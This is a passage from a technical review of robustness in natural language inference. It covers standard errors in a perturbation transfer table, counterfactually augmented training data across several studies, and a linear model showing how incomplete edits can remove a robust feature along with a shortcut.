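Some of the differences in the transfer table may also be noise. If a model has a true accuracy of *p* and answers *n* randomly chosen questions, the standard error of its score is √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*). At 60% accuracy, this is 1.5 percentage points with 1,000 questions, the likely size of each perturbed test set, and 2.2 points with 500, the size Gupta and colleagues give in their appendix.

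A change in score between two models has a larger standard error than a single score, because both scores are uncertain. With 1,000 questions, the standard error of the change would be about 2.2 points if the two models' errors were independent. The table below divides each change from the baseline by its standard error, assuming independence.

| Trained on | Character | Negation | Number | Location | Paraphrase |
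|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character | +0.9 | −1.4 | −1.4 | −2.0 | +0.6 |
| Negation | −2.0 | +11.8 | +1.2 | −0.2 | −2.2 |
| Number | −4.5 | +1.2 | +9.8 | +6.8 | −4.4 |
| Location | −4.5 | +3.1 | +9.3 | +8.8 | −6.3 |
| Paraphrase | +0.5 | −2.8 | +1.5 | −1.2 | −0.1 |

The usual threshold for a single comparison is about 2 standard errors. One of the 20 off-diagonal cells would be expected to pass it by chance even if training had no effect. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% error rate by 20, which raises the threshold to about 3 standard errors.

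Seven off-diagonal cells pass, all in the number and location rows. Training on either of these perturbations improved accuracy on the other and reduced it on character errors and paraphrases. Location training also improved accuracy on negations. With 500 questions, every value in the table would shrink by a factor of 1.4, and only the improvement on negations would no longer pass.

The data don't support the apparent link between character errors and paraphrases, because each gain is only about half a standard error. The harm that negation training did to both is more plausible, at about 2 standard errors, but it doesn't pass the stricter threshold.

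These calculations are probably too strict, because all the models started from the same weights and must share many of their errors. When two models answer the same questions, the standard error of the difference in their accuracy, *δ*, is √((*d* − *δ*²) / *n*), where *d* is the share of questions that exactly one of them gets right. If *d* were 20%, the standard error for a small change would be 1.4 points instead of 2.2, and the 6.1-point loss on negations after paraphrase training would pass easily. Calculating *d* requires each model's answers to the individual questions.

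On clean data, the standard error of a change is about 1.5 points. The losses on alpha-1 after number, location and negation training are far larger than that, but the 2.56-point gain after character training is only 1.75 standard errors. The true uncertainty is probably somewhat greater, because a model that misreads one table may get several of its nine hypotheses wrong.

The variation discussed so far comes from the choice of test questions, but accuracy would also vary if the training were repeated. The five-fold cross-validation in *Is My Model Using The Right Evidence?* gives a rough idea of how much. The standard deviation of RoBERTa's accuracy there was 1.4 points on alpha-1 and alpha-3, and 1.9 points on alpha-2.

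Every cell in a row of the transfer table depends on the same training run, so the seven cells that remain after allowing for sampling error come from only two runs. Those runs lost 10.0 and 9.9 points on character errors. This agreement is reassuring, but a lack of entailments in both training sets would also produce it. Most of the cells that label balance would struggle to explain are within sampling error, and label balance is the obvious possible explanation for the seven that remain.

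### Stable accuracy without the needed information

It would be natural to read the cells that hardly changed as good news, meaning that the training left the model's robustness intact. But a score can also stay up because the edit left a shortcut in place. In their word-removal experiments, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis measured the share of above-chance performance that survives:

*R* = 100 × (*s*ₚ − *c*) / (*s*₀ − *c*)

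Here *s*₀ is the score on clean text, *s*ₚ is the score on perturbed text and *c* is the score expected from guessing. RoBERTa scored 87.8% on MultiNLI and 72.8% with all the nouns removed, so *R* = 100 × (72.8 − 33.3) / (87.8 − 33.3) = 72. On ANLI, a dataset whose annotators wrote hypotheses to fool strong models, another version of RoBERTa kept only 24% of its above-chance score.

The seven large language models that answered directly showed the same contrast, keeping 36% to 70% on MultiNLI and 14% to 29% on ANLI. The eighth, Grok 4.7, which reasons before it answers, kept 43% on MultiNLI and 38% on ANLI, but it was tested on only 400 items per task.

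To rule out memorisation, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis built new items from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026. Two models that they didn't evaluate wrote most of the hypotheses, and volunteers checked the items. Of the 368 that passed, 168 imitated MultiNLI's style, 148 avoided its best-known cues, such as negation in contradictions, and 52 paired sentences from earlier and later versions of Wikipedia articles.

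With nouns removed from the input, the eight large models kept 50% to 75% of their performance on the MultiNLI-style items and 37% to 57% on the cue-free ones. The order reversed when only nouns and verbs were left, which meant words like "not" were removed. The seven models tested this way kept 42% to 59% on the MultiNLI-style items and 62% to 74% on the cue-free ones. This reversal is the best evidence for shortcuts, because a general difference in difficulty between the two styles wouldn't produce it.

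The samples are small, and most items had only one annotator. The cue-free hypotheses were also longer. All eight models answered the same items, so their agreement is weaker evidence than eight separate experiments. Still, the models scored 93% to 98% on the intact cue-free items, so they can evidently draw these inferences without the cues. Their stable scores on damaged MultiNLI text reflect the dataset more than the models' abilities.

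The same caution applies to gains from training. When Talman and Chatzikyriakidis fine-tuned RoBERTa on MultiNLI with the nouns removed, its accuracy on noun-free test pairs rose from 72.8% to 77.7%, and its clean accuracy fell by only 2 points. Many of the noun-free pairs are difficult or impossible for people to label, so the gain can hardly come from better reasoning about what the sentences mean, even though in an inoculation experiment it would look like a partial fix with little loss of clean accuracy.

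They also found that damaged text can push a model towards a single answer. When nouns were removed from MultiNLI, Muse Glimmer 30B gave the same answer to 96% of items, compared with 63% on clean text. To correct for this, they subtracted each label's average score over all items from its score on each item, then chose the label with the highest result. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro on noun-free MultiNLI, the correction raised *R* from 22% to 49%, so more than a third of the apparent loss came from a preference for one answer.

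The correction suits alpha-1, where the three labels are equally common, and it needs no further training. Applying it to the location specialist would show how much of the 17-point loss came from a bias toward predicting "contradiction".

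## Counterfactual edits of one type tested on other types

The INFOTABS transfer table has no control model trained on additional ordinary examples, but experiments with counterfactually augmented data include one. This term, from *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton, 2019), means training pairs in which a minimal edit of an example changes its correct label.

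Paid crowdworkers edited pairs from SNLI. In one pair, the premise describes a woman crouching on a river bank and washing dishes. The hypothesis "A woman washes dishes in the river while camping" is neutral, because the premise doesn't mention camping. A worker deleted "while camping", which changed the label to entailment. Training on both versions can teach a model to attend to those two words, since the rest of the text is the same.

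For each of 1,666 training pairs, workers wrote one edited hypothesis and one edited premise for each of the two labels the pair didn't already have. This produced 6,664 edited pairs, and other workers checked the labels.

The choice of which sentence to edit also affected transfer. BERT scored 59.5% on edited hypotheses after training on the 1,666 original pairs, but only 50.1% after training on 3,332 pairs with edited premises. Its SNLI accuracy was also lower after training on edited premises, at 50.6% compared with 72.2% for the original pairs. A likely cause is that the edited premises reverse shortcuts based on the hypothesis's wording. A hypothesis written as a contradiction appears in the edited-premise set only with premises that make it entailed or neutral, so wording that suggests contradiction in SNLI is paired with the other two labels. Training on the originals and both kinds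 of edit brought SNLI accuracy back up to 73.5%.

### Training on one edit type

Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, used linguistic rules to sort these edits into six types. The counts below include both the original and the edited examples.

| Type | What changes | Example | Available for training | Test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
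| Lexical | A few words, each replaced by the same part of speech | "swimming" becomes "running" | 1,568 | 406 |
| Insertion | Words are only added | "the man" becomes "the tall man" | 1,462 | 376 |
| Resemantic | A short phrase, with the rest of the sentence structure intact | "saw" becomes "had just met" | 2,760 | 640 |
| Quantifier | A number or quantity word | "many children" becomes "three children" | 344 | 206 |
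| Negation | A negating word | "is" becomes "is not" | 200 | 80 |
| Deletion | Words are only removed | "the lazy person" becomes "the person" | 562 | 250 |

Only the first three types had enough examples to train on. For each type, Joshi and He fine-tuned RoBERTa on 700 original SNLI examples and an edited version of each. Their baseline was RoBERTa fine-tuned on 1,400 unedited SNLI examples. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of accuracy, in per cent, over five random seeds.

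| Trained on | Lexical | Insertion | Resemantic | Quantifier | Negation | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SNLI | 75.2 ± 0.3 | 74.9 ± 1.1 | 76.8 ± 0.7 | 74.4 ± 0.2 | 69.3 ± 2.1 | 65.8 ± 2.3 |
| Lexical | **79.7 ± 2.1** | 68.6 ± 5.3 | 71.5 ± 3.1 | 69.9 ± 3.8 | 66.0 ± 3.0 | 61.8 ± 5.3 |
| Insertion | 67.8 ± 4.0 | **79.3 ± 0.4** | 70.5 ± 2.2 | 66.3 ± 3.1 | 55.0 ± 4.1 | 69.8 ± 2.4 |
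| Resemantic | 77.1 ± 2.1 | 76.4 ± 1.1 | **75.3 ± 1.1** | 71.3 ± 0.4 | 66.8 ± 1.7 | 70.2 ± 1.1 |

Training on lexical edits and training on insertion edits each beat training on ordinary data by more than 4 points on the same type of edit. Lexical training did worse than ordinary data on all five other types, by 3.3 to 6.3 points. Insertion training did worse on four of the other five, including negation, where it scored 55.0% against 69.3% for ordinary data.

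The exception was deletion, where training on insertions gained 4.0 points. A deletion reverses an insertion, so with both types of edit to the hypothesis, the longer version will often be the neutral one, as with "while camping". A model that had learned to treat added detail as a sign of neutrality would do well on both types and badly on negation, where an added "not" often produces a contradiction. This explanation is a conjecture, because Joshi and He don't give label counts for each type.

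Training on resemantic edits gave better results than training on ordinary data for lexical edits, insertions and deletions, none of which were in the resemantic training data. Joshi and He attribute this to the breadth of the resemantic category, since replacing any phrase includes replacing a single word. Phrase replacements can also lengthen or shorten a sentence, which may explain the gains on insertions and deletions. On resemantic edits themselves, however, resemantic training showed no benefit, scoring slightly lower than ordinary data, by 1.5 points.

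Joshi and He chose the best version of each model by its accuracy on development examples with the same kind of edit as its training data. This favours the trained type, because a different stopping point might have given better scores on the other five types.

### How much depends on the sample

The five seeds change the random initialisation but not the training examples. In an appendix, Joshi and He repeated the experiment with five different subsamples of the data. They also ran a larger version with 7,000 training examples, 10% of them edited. For all three versions, the next table gives the change in percentage points from ordinary SNLI data.

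| Trained on | Version | Lexical | Insertion | Resemantic | Quantifier | Negation | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical | 1,400, one sample | **+4.5** | −6.3 | −5.3 | −4.5 | −3.3 | −4.0 |
| Lexical | 1,400, five samples | **+6.8** | +2.7 | +1.1 | +3.3 | +2.0 | +3.4 |
| Lexical | 7,000, 10% edited | **+3.6** | −0.8 | +1.0 | −0.2 | +0.8 | −0.2 |
| Insertion | 1,400, one sample | −7.3 | **+4.4** | −6.2 | −8.1 | −14.3 | +4.0 |
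| Insertion | 1,400, five samples | −4.0 | **+7.6** | −2.1 | −1.0 | −9.0 | +5.2 |
| Insertion | 7,000, 10% edited | +0.5 | **+0.9** | +0.7 | +1.0 | 0.0 | +0.6 |
| Resemantic | 1,400, one sample | +2.0 | +1.5 | **−1.5** | −3.1 | −2.5 | +4.4 |
| Resemantic | 1,400, five samples | +2.2 | +5.2 | **+1.6** | +1.7 | +0.5 | +6.8 |
| Resemantic | 7,000, 10% edited | +1.3 | −0.1 | **+1.2** | +0.7 | −1.5 | +3.0 |

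With five samples, lexical and resemantic training both beat training on ordinary data on all six types. The mean change on types a model hadn't trained on was +1.2 points, compared with −3.5 in the main experiment. The main experiment happened to use a good sample of ordinary examples, and its lexical models did unusually badly.

Joshi and He say that most of their trends hold across the subsamples. The gains on the trained type of edit do hold. Their broader claim, that training on one type of edit often leaves a model worse on other types than training on ordinary data would, holds only for insertions.

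Even the fall on negation is less certain than its size suggests, because the negation test set has only 80 examples. On that set, 14.3 points is about 11 examples and 9.0 points is about 7. The standard error of such a difference is roughly 7.6 points if the two models' errors are independent. More random seeds wouldn't solve this, because every run would use the same 80 test examples.

The 7,000-example version still had 700 edited examples, but their share fell from half to a tenth. The loss on negation after insertion training disappeared, and no score fell by more than 1.5 points. The gains on the trained type also shrank, from 7.6 points to 0.9 for insertions. Joshi and He suggest that the extra ordinary examples keep the model from overfitting to one kind of edit. This version is more relevant to anyone who already has a large training set.

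### Replacing ordinary examples and adding to them

In these experiments, edited examples replace ordinary ones in a training set of fixed size. Inoculation instead adds edited examples to the training of a model that can already do the task, so a drop in accuracy means something different in each case.

When the training set size is fixed, a drop in performance shows that the model learned less about the tested type from the edits than it would have from the ordinary examples they replaced. The amount of data can't explain the drop. Nor does the drop show that the edits damaged an existing ability, because the model had not learned the task beforehand. This design suits someone deciding how to spend a budget for labelled data.

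After inoculation, a drop means the model lost something it could do before, but a gain is harder to interpret without a control for the extra training. The INFOTABS location specialist's 17-point drop on alpha-1 was therefore a real loss of ability on that test. The 14 points on negation here are instead a shortfall relative to a different use of the same budget.

Joshi and He don't report a model trained on the 700 original examples alone, which would have linked the two designs. If that model had scored above 55% on negation, the insertion edits would have lowered accuracy as well as taking the place of other training examples. An earlier experiment on the full collection of edits did include such a model.

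### Edited data against the same amount of ordinary data

In *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) trained RoBERTa on three sets: the 1,666 original pairs, those pairs plus all 6,664 edits, and a sample of ordinary SNLI pairs as large as the second set (about 8,300). They drew the ordinary sample five times and trained 20 models on each set, varying the seeds and settings.

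On MultiNLI, whose texts come from different sources than SNLI's, training on the edited set gave better results than training on the originals alone, but no better than training on the same number of ordinary pairs. Huang and colleagues cite evidence that crowdworkers take about as long to edit an example as to write a new one. If so, edits don't save money either.

The edited set also had less varied language, with 42,500 distinct four-word sequences compared with 60,200 in the ordinary sample. This is expected when people are asked to change as little as possible.

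Results were worse on the negation stress test, which adds "and false is not true" to each hypothesis. Models trained on the edited set scored below both other groups of models, including those trained on only the 1,666 originals. The edited set contained those same originals plus the edits, so adding the edits lowered the scores.

Huang and colleagues guessed that the edits had strengthened the association between negation and contradiction, and Joshi and He later confirmed this by counting. Contradictions were already the largest group among SNLI hypotheses containing "no", "not" or "n't", and the edits increased their share. Workers who needed to write a contradiction evidently often used a negating word. In Joshi and He's own comparison, which used training sets of equal size, models scored 49.6% on the negation stress test after training on edited data and 57.5% after training on ordinary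 data. On MultiNLI hypotheses that contain a negation but aren't contradictions, the scores were 55.7% and 63.3%.

The edits also strengthened another shortcut by raising the share of entailments among pairs whose hypothesis takes more than 90% of its words from the premise. This did not visibly lower scores on HANS, a challenge set aimed at that shortcut, because models from both kinds of training already scored below 10% on its non-entailed pairs.

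Joshi and He blame the limited variety of the edits, and they prove for a simple linear model that editing one useful feature can stop the model from learning another. To test this on text, they started with insertions alone and added one edit type at a time, keeping the total at 1,400 examples. Accuracy on MultiNLI rose as they added types. But they started with the type that transferred worst, so part of the rise may come from having fewer insertions. Starting with resemantic edits would have been a harder test.

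Models trained on counterfactually edited data did better on MultiNLI than models trained on ordinary data when the training set had fewer than about 2,000 examples. With more examples, the performance of models trained on edited data levelled off, and models trained on ordinary data overtook them. New ordinary examples keep adding new vocabulary and situations, while further edits by crowdworkers seem to repeat the same few changes.

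The benefit also depended on the model. BERT scored about the same on MultiNLI after training on edited data (60.2%) as after training on ordinary data (59.7%). RoBERTa, which had more pre-training, scored lower with edited data (70.0%) than with ordinary data (73.8%). A stronger model can probably learn more from ordinary examples, so it loses more accuracy when edits replace them.

### Edits written by language models

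If crowdworkers' edits are too uniform, a language model might supply more varied ones. In *CORE*, Dixit, Paranjape and colleagues (2022) retrieved naturally occurring text and had a language model use it to edit examples. They reported better accuracy on unfamiliar datasets than with other augmentation methods.

In *DISCO*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022) addressed the lack of variety on a larger scale. They split SNLI premises into phrases, blanked out one phrase at a time and asked GPT-3 to fill the gap so that a chosen new label would apply. They discarded edits that relied on negating words or copied too much of the hypothesis, then used a separate NLI model to keep only those that made the new label much more probable. Human annotators found that 83% of a sample had the intended label, about the same as for crowdworkers' edits. The wording was far more varied than in the crowdworkers'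 edits.

They trained RoBERTa-large on several mixtures. The stress-test column below covers only the distraction tests (added tautologies) and noise tests (spelling errors) of Naik and colleagues, not antonymy or numerical reasoning. MultiNLI-hard consists of pairs that can't be solved from the hypothesis alone. Accuracy is in per cent.

| Training data | Examples | Stress tests | HANS | MultiNLI-hard (matched) |
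|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI subset | 100,000 | 69.5 | 65.8 | 78.0 |
| SNLI subset and crowdworkers' edits | 108,330 | 71.3 | 65.5 | 79.0 |
| SNLI subset and DISCO | 165,418 | 77.0 | 70.1 | 80.5 |
| DISCO alone | 75,000 | 76.3 | 70.7 | 79.2 |
| All of SNLI | 549,367 | 72.4 | 73.1 | 78.5 |

The 75,000 DISCO examples did better than 100,000 ordinary ones in all three columns, so the amount of data can't explain the advantage. On the stress tests, they also beat the full SNLI training set, which is seven times larger. This is the best evidence that edited data can be more useful than ordinary data.

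Chen and colleagues' result could have causes other than variety. They edited examples from a part of SNLI that models find ambiguous, and their filter passed on some of a strong NLI model's judgement. They also combine the distraction and noise tests into a single score, which could hide a loss on one of them behind gains on others.

Most later comparisons don't control for training set size. Yang, Hwang and So (2024), in *Relation-based Counterfactual Data Augmentation and Contrastive Learning for Robustifying Natural Language Inference*, swapped nouns automatically and generated new sentences with T5. When they added the results to the original SNLI pairs from Kaushik and colleagues' collection, RoBERTa's accuracy rose from 51.5% to 59.3% on human-edited premises and from 58.5% to 69.7% on matched MultiNLI pairs. Adding ordinary pairs instead might have produced part of these gains. *iFlip*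 (2026) has the same limitation because its augmented training set adds an edited copy of every original example, making it twice as large as the baseline's.

Newer generators still make mistakes with labels. In *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages*, Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) had three open-weight models with 7 to 70 billion parameters edit pairs from XNLI, a multilingual version of MultiNLI. Only 43% to 51% of the English edits flipped the classifier's prediction as intended. A common error was adding a "not" that left the label unchanged or made it unclear. When Wang and colleagues added the edits to training data in six languages, a multilingual BERT gained 1.2 to 2.4 points in English but lost 1.3 to 3.8 in Swahili.

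In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, Román Jaimes (2025) used edits in a way similar to inoculation. He started with ELECTRA-Small, an encoder already trained on SNLI, and looked for two-word phrases that give away the label, such as "nobody is". GPT-5-mini then rewrote the premises of examples containing these phrases so that the same hypothesis had a different label. Two language models had to approve each edit.

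He fine-tuned the encoder on 14,631 original examples and their edited versions, either alone or mixed with an equal number of ordinary SNLI examples, which he redrew every epoch. Consistency is the share of original-and-edited pairs in which the model labels both versions correctly.

| Training | SNLI accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 89.4% | 63.5% |
| Contrast examples alone | 84.1% | 81.0% |
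| Contrast and ordinary examples | 88.4% | 81.0% |

Mixing in ordinary data prevented most of the damage without reducing the benefit. Román Jaimes attributes the damage to catastrophic forgetting, but the label balance could also be responsible. His procedure never produces a neutral example, so only a sixth of the contrast set is neutral, compared with a third of SNLI. Adding the ordinary pairs raises that share to a quarter. *SALAD* (2025) also leaves neutral examples out of its generated edits. A run on contrast examples with balanced labels and no ordinary data would show whether the model had forgotten SNLI or had only learned to predict neutral less often.

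## A linear model in which editing one feature hides another

Joshi and He use a small mathematical model to explain why training on one kind of edit could weaken a classifier on others. Their motivating example has a premise about a lady standing beside her two children, who are eating pizza. The premise entails that the two children are eating something, and changing "eating" to "drinking" produces a contradiction. The word "two" appears in both the entailed and the contradicted hypothesis, so in this pair alone it seems unrelated to the label. But when a different edit changes "two" to "three", the number determines the label.

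### Robust and spurious features

A feature is robust if its relation to the label is the same in training and testing, and spurious if that relation can change. In NLI, whether the hypothesis gives the same number of children as the premise is a robust feature. Shortcuts, such as associating "not" with contradiction, rely on spurious features.

The set-up comes from *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020), which avoids the word "spurious". In its model, the label comes first and influences all the features, so even the unstable correlations have a real cause.

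### The data and the least-squares solution

The label *y* is +1 or −1 with equal probability. To keep the algebra short, suppose there are only three features: two robust ones, *x*₁ and *x*₂, and a spurious one, *x*ₛ. Each is the label times a constant, plus independent Gaussian noise with variance 1:

*x*ᵢ = *y*μᵢ + noise

The constant μᵢ measures how strongly the feature indicates the label. Since *y*² = 1, three averages follow:

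- a feature times the label averages μᵢ
- a feature squared averages 1 + μᵢ²
- the product of two different features averages μᵢμⱼ

The classifier computes a weighted sum, *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + *w*ₛ*x*ₛ, and answers with its sign. Least squares chooses the weights that minimise the average squared difference between this sum and *y*. At the minimum, the remaining error is uncorrelated with every feature, which gives one equation per feature:

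*w*ᵢ + μᵢ(μ₁*w*₁ + μ₂*w*₂ + μₛ*w*ₛ) = μᵢ

The bracket is the same in all three equations, so each weight is proportional to its μᵢ. Solving for the constant gives

*w*ᵢ = μᵢ / (1 + μ₁² + μ₂² + μₛ²)

The spurious feature gets its weight from the same formula as the robust features. Each robust feature is a noisy indicator of the label, so adding the spurious feature as a third indicator improves the prediction. The ideal classifier for conditions that change would use only the robust features, with weights μᵢ / (1 + μ₁² + μ₂²) and *w*ₛ = 0.

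Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, had analysed a similar model in which the features cause the label. In that model, least squares gives the non-causal feature no weight if the causal feature is measured exactly, but some weight once there is measurement noise.

### What the edits do to the weights

An edit that flips the label moves a feature by −2*y*μᵢ, to the average position of the opposite class. The table shows the average features of an original example with label +1 and of two possible edited copies.

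| Example | Label | *x*₁ | *x*₂ | *x*ₛ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | +1 | μ₁ | μ₂ | μₛ |
| Both robust features edited | −1 | −μ₁ | −μ₂ | μₛ |
| Only *x*₁ edited | −1 | −μ₁ | μ₂ | μₛ |

Suppose every original has a copy with both robust features edited, and the classifier trains on both originals and copies. The spurious feature times the label averages μₛ in the originals and −μₛ in the copies, so the feature is uncorrelated with the label overall. Its products with *x*₁ and *x*₂ also average to zero. The equation for the spurious feature becomes (1 + μₛ²)*w*ₛ = 0, so *w*ₛ = 0. The edits change the robust features along with the label, so their equations are those of the ideal classifier. Complete editing therefore removes the shortcut and leaves the robust features with their ideal weights.

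Now suppose that the copies change only *x*₁. The second robust feature stays still while the label flips, exactly as the spurious feature does. Its correlations with the label and with *x*₁ both average to zero. The remaining equations for *x*₂ and *x*ₛ are

(1 + μ₂²)*w*₂ + μ₂μₛ*w*ₛ = 0

μ₂μₛ*w*₂ + (1 + μₛ²)*w*ₛ = 0

and their only solution is *w*₂ = *w*ₛ = 0. The classifier is left with *w*₁ = μ₁ / (1 + μ₁²). It has lost the shortcut, but also a feature that it would have used without the edits.

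Fan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Unlock the Potential of Counterfactually-Augmented Data in Out-Of-Distribution Generalization*, derive the same zero weight from Fisher's linear discriminant, an older method for separating two classes. They call the effect "myopia" and expect it to be small in sentiment analysis, where a few words carry most of the meaning and an edit usually changes them.

### Proposition 1 and its threshold

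Incomplete editing removes a bad feature and a good one, so whether it helps depends on how much of the robust information the edits cover. Joshi and He measure a classifier's error as the average squared difference between its output and the ideal classifier's output on unedited data. They set the noise variance, μ₁² + μ₂² and μₛ² all to 1. The edited feature's share of the robust signal is then *a* = μ₁². (With several features in each group, *a* is the squared length of the edited group's mean vector.) According to their Proposition 1, incomplete editing does worse than no augmentation when *a* is below (1 + √13)/6, or about 0.77.

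The correct threshold under these assumptions is 0.5. Without augmentation, the weights are μᵢ/3 and the error is 1/6. This holds whether the spurious feature keeps its relation to the label in the test data or loses it. For incomplete editing, let *A* = μ₁*x*₁ + μ₂*x*₂ and *B* = μ₁*x*₁. The ideal output is *A*/2 and the classifier's output is *B*/(1 + *a*), so the error is the average of

*A*²/4 + *B*²/(1 + *a*)² − *AB*/(1 + *a*)

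The first term averages 1/2 and the second *a*/(1 + *a*), as in the paper's appendix, but the third term differs. The average of *AB* is the average of *B*², which is *a* + *a*², plus μ₁μ₂ times the average of *x*₁*x*₂. The average of *x*₁*x*₂ is μ₁μ₂, so the added part is μ₁²μ₂² = *a*(1 − *a*) and the total is 2*a*. The appendix instead sets the average of *x*₁*x*₂ to zero, which leaves *a* + *a*².

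The average is zero in the augmented training set, but the error is measured on unedited data. In that data, the two features are positively correlated across both labels, although they are independent given the label. The appendix's matrix of average products, I + μμᵀ, contains the missing term.

With the term restored, the error is

1/2 + *a*/(1 + *a*) − 2*a*/(1 + *a*) = (1 − *a*) / (2(1 + *a*))

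which equals 1/6 at *a* = 0.5.

| *a* | No augmentation | Incomplete edits | Incomplete edits, appendix formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.167 | 0.300 | 0.450 |
| 0.50 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.333 |
| 0.60 | 0.167 | 0.125 | 0.275 |
| 0.80 | 0.167 | 0.056 | 0.144 |

The correction reverses the verdict for values of *a* between 0.5 and 0.77, where incomplete edits help. Below 0.5, the proposition's conclusion stands.

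The equations of Fan and colleagues provide an independent check. They can be used to compare the direction of each classifier's weights with the ideal direction. With the same norms, the two classifiers differ equally from the ideal direction at *a* = 0.5.

The threshold also depends on the strength of the shortcut. If μₛ² is some other value *s*, both methods give a threshold of *a* = 1/(1 + *s*). To be worthwhile, edits must cover nearly all of the robust signal when the shortcut is weak, but much less when it is strong. Another version of the paper gives the condition for harm as μ₂² > *s*, which is sufficient but stricter than necessary.

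### Two cases in numbers

For *a* = 0.25, the constants are μ₁ = 0.5, μ₂ = 0.87 and μₛ = 1. For *a* = 0.8, they are 0.89, 0.45 and 1. The table gives the weights and two accuracies. The first is for unedited data in which the spurious feature is no longer related to the label. The second is for training-like examples mixed with copies in which only *x*₂ has been edited, which represents testing on an untrained perturbation.

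| *a* | Training | *w*₁ | *w*₂ | *w*ₛ | Accuracy without the spurious relation | Accuracy on *x*₂ edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | No augmentation | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.33 | 76.0% | 64.2% |
| 0.25 | Only *x*₁ edited | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 69.1% | 50.0% |
| 0.80 | No augmentation | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.33 | 76.0% | 52.5% |
| 0.80 | Only *x*₁ edited | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 81.4% | 50.0% |

The edits lower the score on unedited data by 7 points in the first case and raise it by 5 in the second. The ideal classifier would score 84.1% in both cases. If the spurious relation still held, the classifier trained without edits would score 92.1%, and no edits would improve on that.

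The last column has no threshold. A classifier with *w*₂ = 0 gives the same answer before and after an edit to *x*₂, so it is right on exactly one example of each pair. The classifier trained without edits does better for every *a* below 1. So in this model, incomplete editing can improve accuracy on new data while making the classifier worse on the edits it did not see. Proposition 1 concerns only the effect on new data.

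### How far the model reaches

The model predicts harm when label-changing edits cover too few features, which fits the drop in performance on negation after insertion training in the smaller SNLI experiments. The predicted harm weakens quickly as the share of edited examples falls, and a small share of such edits can even help. If a fraction *q* of the training set is edited, the correlation between an unedited feature and the label is multiplied by 1 − 2*q*, so it vanishes only when *q* is one half. With a tenth of the examples edited and *a* = 0.25, *w*₂ falls from 0.29 to 0.22, and accuracy without the spurious relation rises slightly, from 76.0% to 77.5%.

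Joshi and He also tested edits on BoolQ, a dataset of yes/no questions about passages, with 683 edited examples in a training set of 9,427. Accuracy on types of edit absent from training rose in 10 of 12 comparisons with training on unedited data, by as much as 11.8 points. The small share of edited examples can explain the lack of harm, but gains this large suggest that different types of edit share features. The linear model treats each feature as either edited or not, so it cannot account for results like those on INFOTABS, where training on location edits helped with number edits.

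A more basic limitation is that the classifier adds up evidence. With *a* = 0.25, an edit to *x*₁ flips the label although most of the robust evidence still supports the old one, so the two features have to compete. But in NLI, one false detail can be enough for a hypothesis to contradict the premise, however well the rest matches. The linear model can't represent a rule that answers "contradiction" whenever any detail is wrong. A network that learned this rule could use both the verb and the number, and edits to one would not count against the other.

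Some evidence suggests that NLI has robust features outside the words people single out. Kaushik and colleagues took NLI examples in which annotators had marked the evidence for the label, and replaced the unmarked words with random ones. This lowered BERT's accuracy on unfamiliar datasets by 2.3% to 5.5%. In sentiment analysis, the same treatment raised a simpler classifier's accuracy on unfamiliar reviews by 1.5%. However, random words also make a sentence harder to interpret, so missing features may not explain all of the NLI loss.

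The theory doesn't cover label-preserving changes such as typos and paraphrases, so it doesn't explain why training on negation would lower accuracy on misspelt text. It also has no training order, unlike inoculation, because least squares finds one solution for the whole dataset. If inoculation used only label-flipped copies and continued until the original training had no remaining effect, *q* would be 1 and the weights on the unedited features would change sign. In practice, inoculation stops long before that, and many of its examples keep their labels.

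The least-squares solution also does not depend on where training starts, whereas a pre-trained network may already use the unedited features. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *PairCFR*, come closer to fine-tuning by analysing cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers. They argue that cross-entropy also favours the edited feature, because changing that feature's weight is the easiest way to separate an original from its edited copy.

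The gradient shows why this happens and why the effect can be limited. For a pair whose original has label 1 and whose copy has label 0, the gradient for the unedited feature's weight is proportional to *p* + *p*′ − 1, where *p* and *p*′ are the probabilities of label 1 that the classifier gives the original and the copy. If the classifier relies on the unedited feature and gives both 0.73, this expression equals 0.46. Once the edited feature has separated them, at 0.99 and 0.05, it equals 0.04. Fine-tuning may therefore stop while the unedited feature still has much of its old weight.

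Both groups propose changes to the training objective. Fan and colleagues look for features useful in both the original and the augmented data, and report improvements of 1.0% to 5.9% on unfamiliar datasets. Qiu and colleagues add a loss that compares each example with many others as well as its own copy, so the classifier draws on more features. Their method beat the alternatives on three of four unfamiliar datasets for both sentiment analysis and NLI.

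The linear model can't explain such gains as a recovery of *x*₂ alone. In the originals and their incomplete copies, *x*₂ and *x*ₛ behave the same way, so no objective can use those data to distinguish the robust feature from the shortcut. A method that restores weight to *x*₂ will also restore it to *x*ₛ, unless pre-training or a wider range of edits provides the missing information.

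## Debiasing and data augmentation measured on many challenge sets

Instead of editing training examples, developers can keep the ordinary ones and reduce how much a model learns from those that a known shortcut already solves. Researchers call this debiasing, with "bias" meaning a shortcut in the dataset. It raises the same question as inoculation, because a model that relies less on one shortcut might rely more on another. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Model-agnostic Debiasing Strategies for Robust Natural Language Inference*, tested models trained on MultiNLI on ten challenge sets to find out. (The first author is not the Liu of the inoculation study.)

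### The challenge sets

The ten sets fall into four groups:

- **Giveaway hypotheses.** SNLI-hard has 3,200 SNLI test pairs that a classifier gets wrong when it sees only the hypothesis. The surface-pattern set has about 370 MultiNLI pairs whose wording usually goes with a different label.
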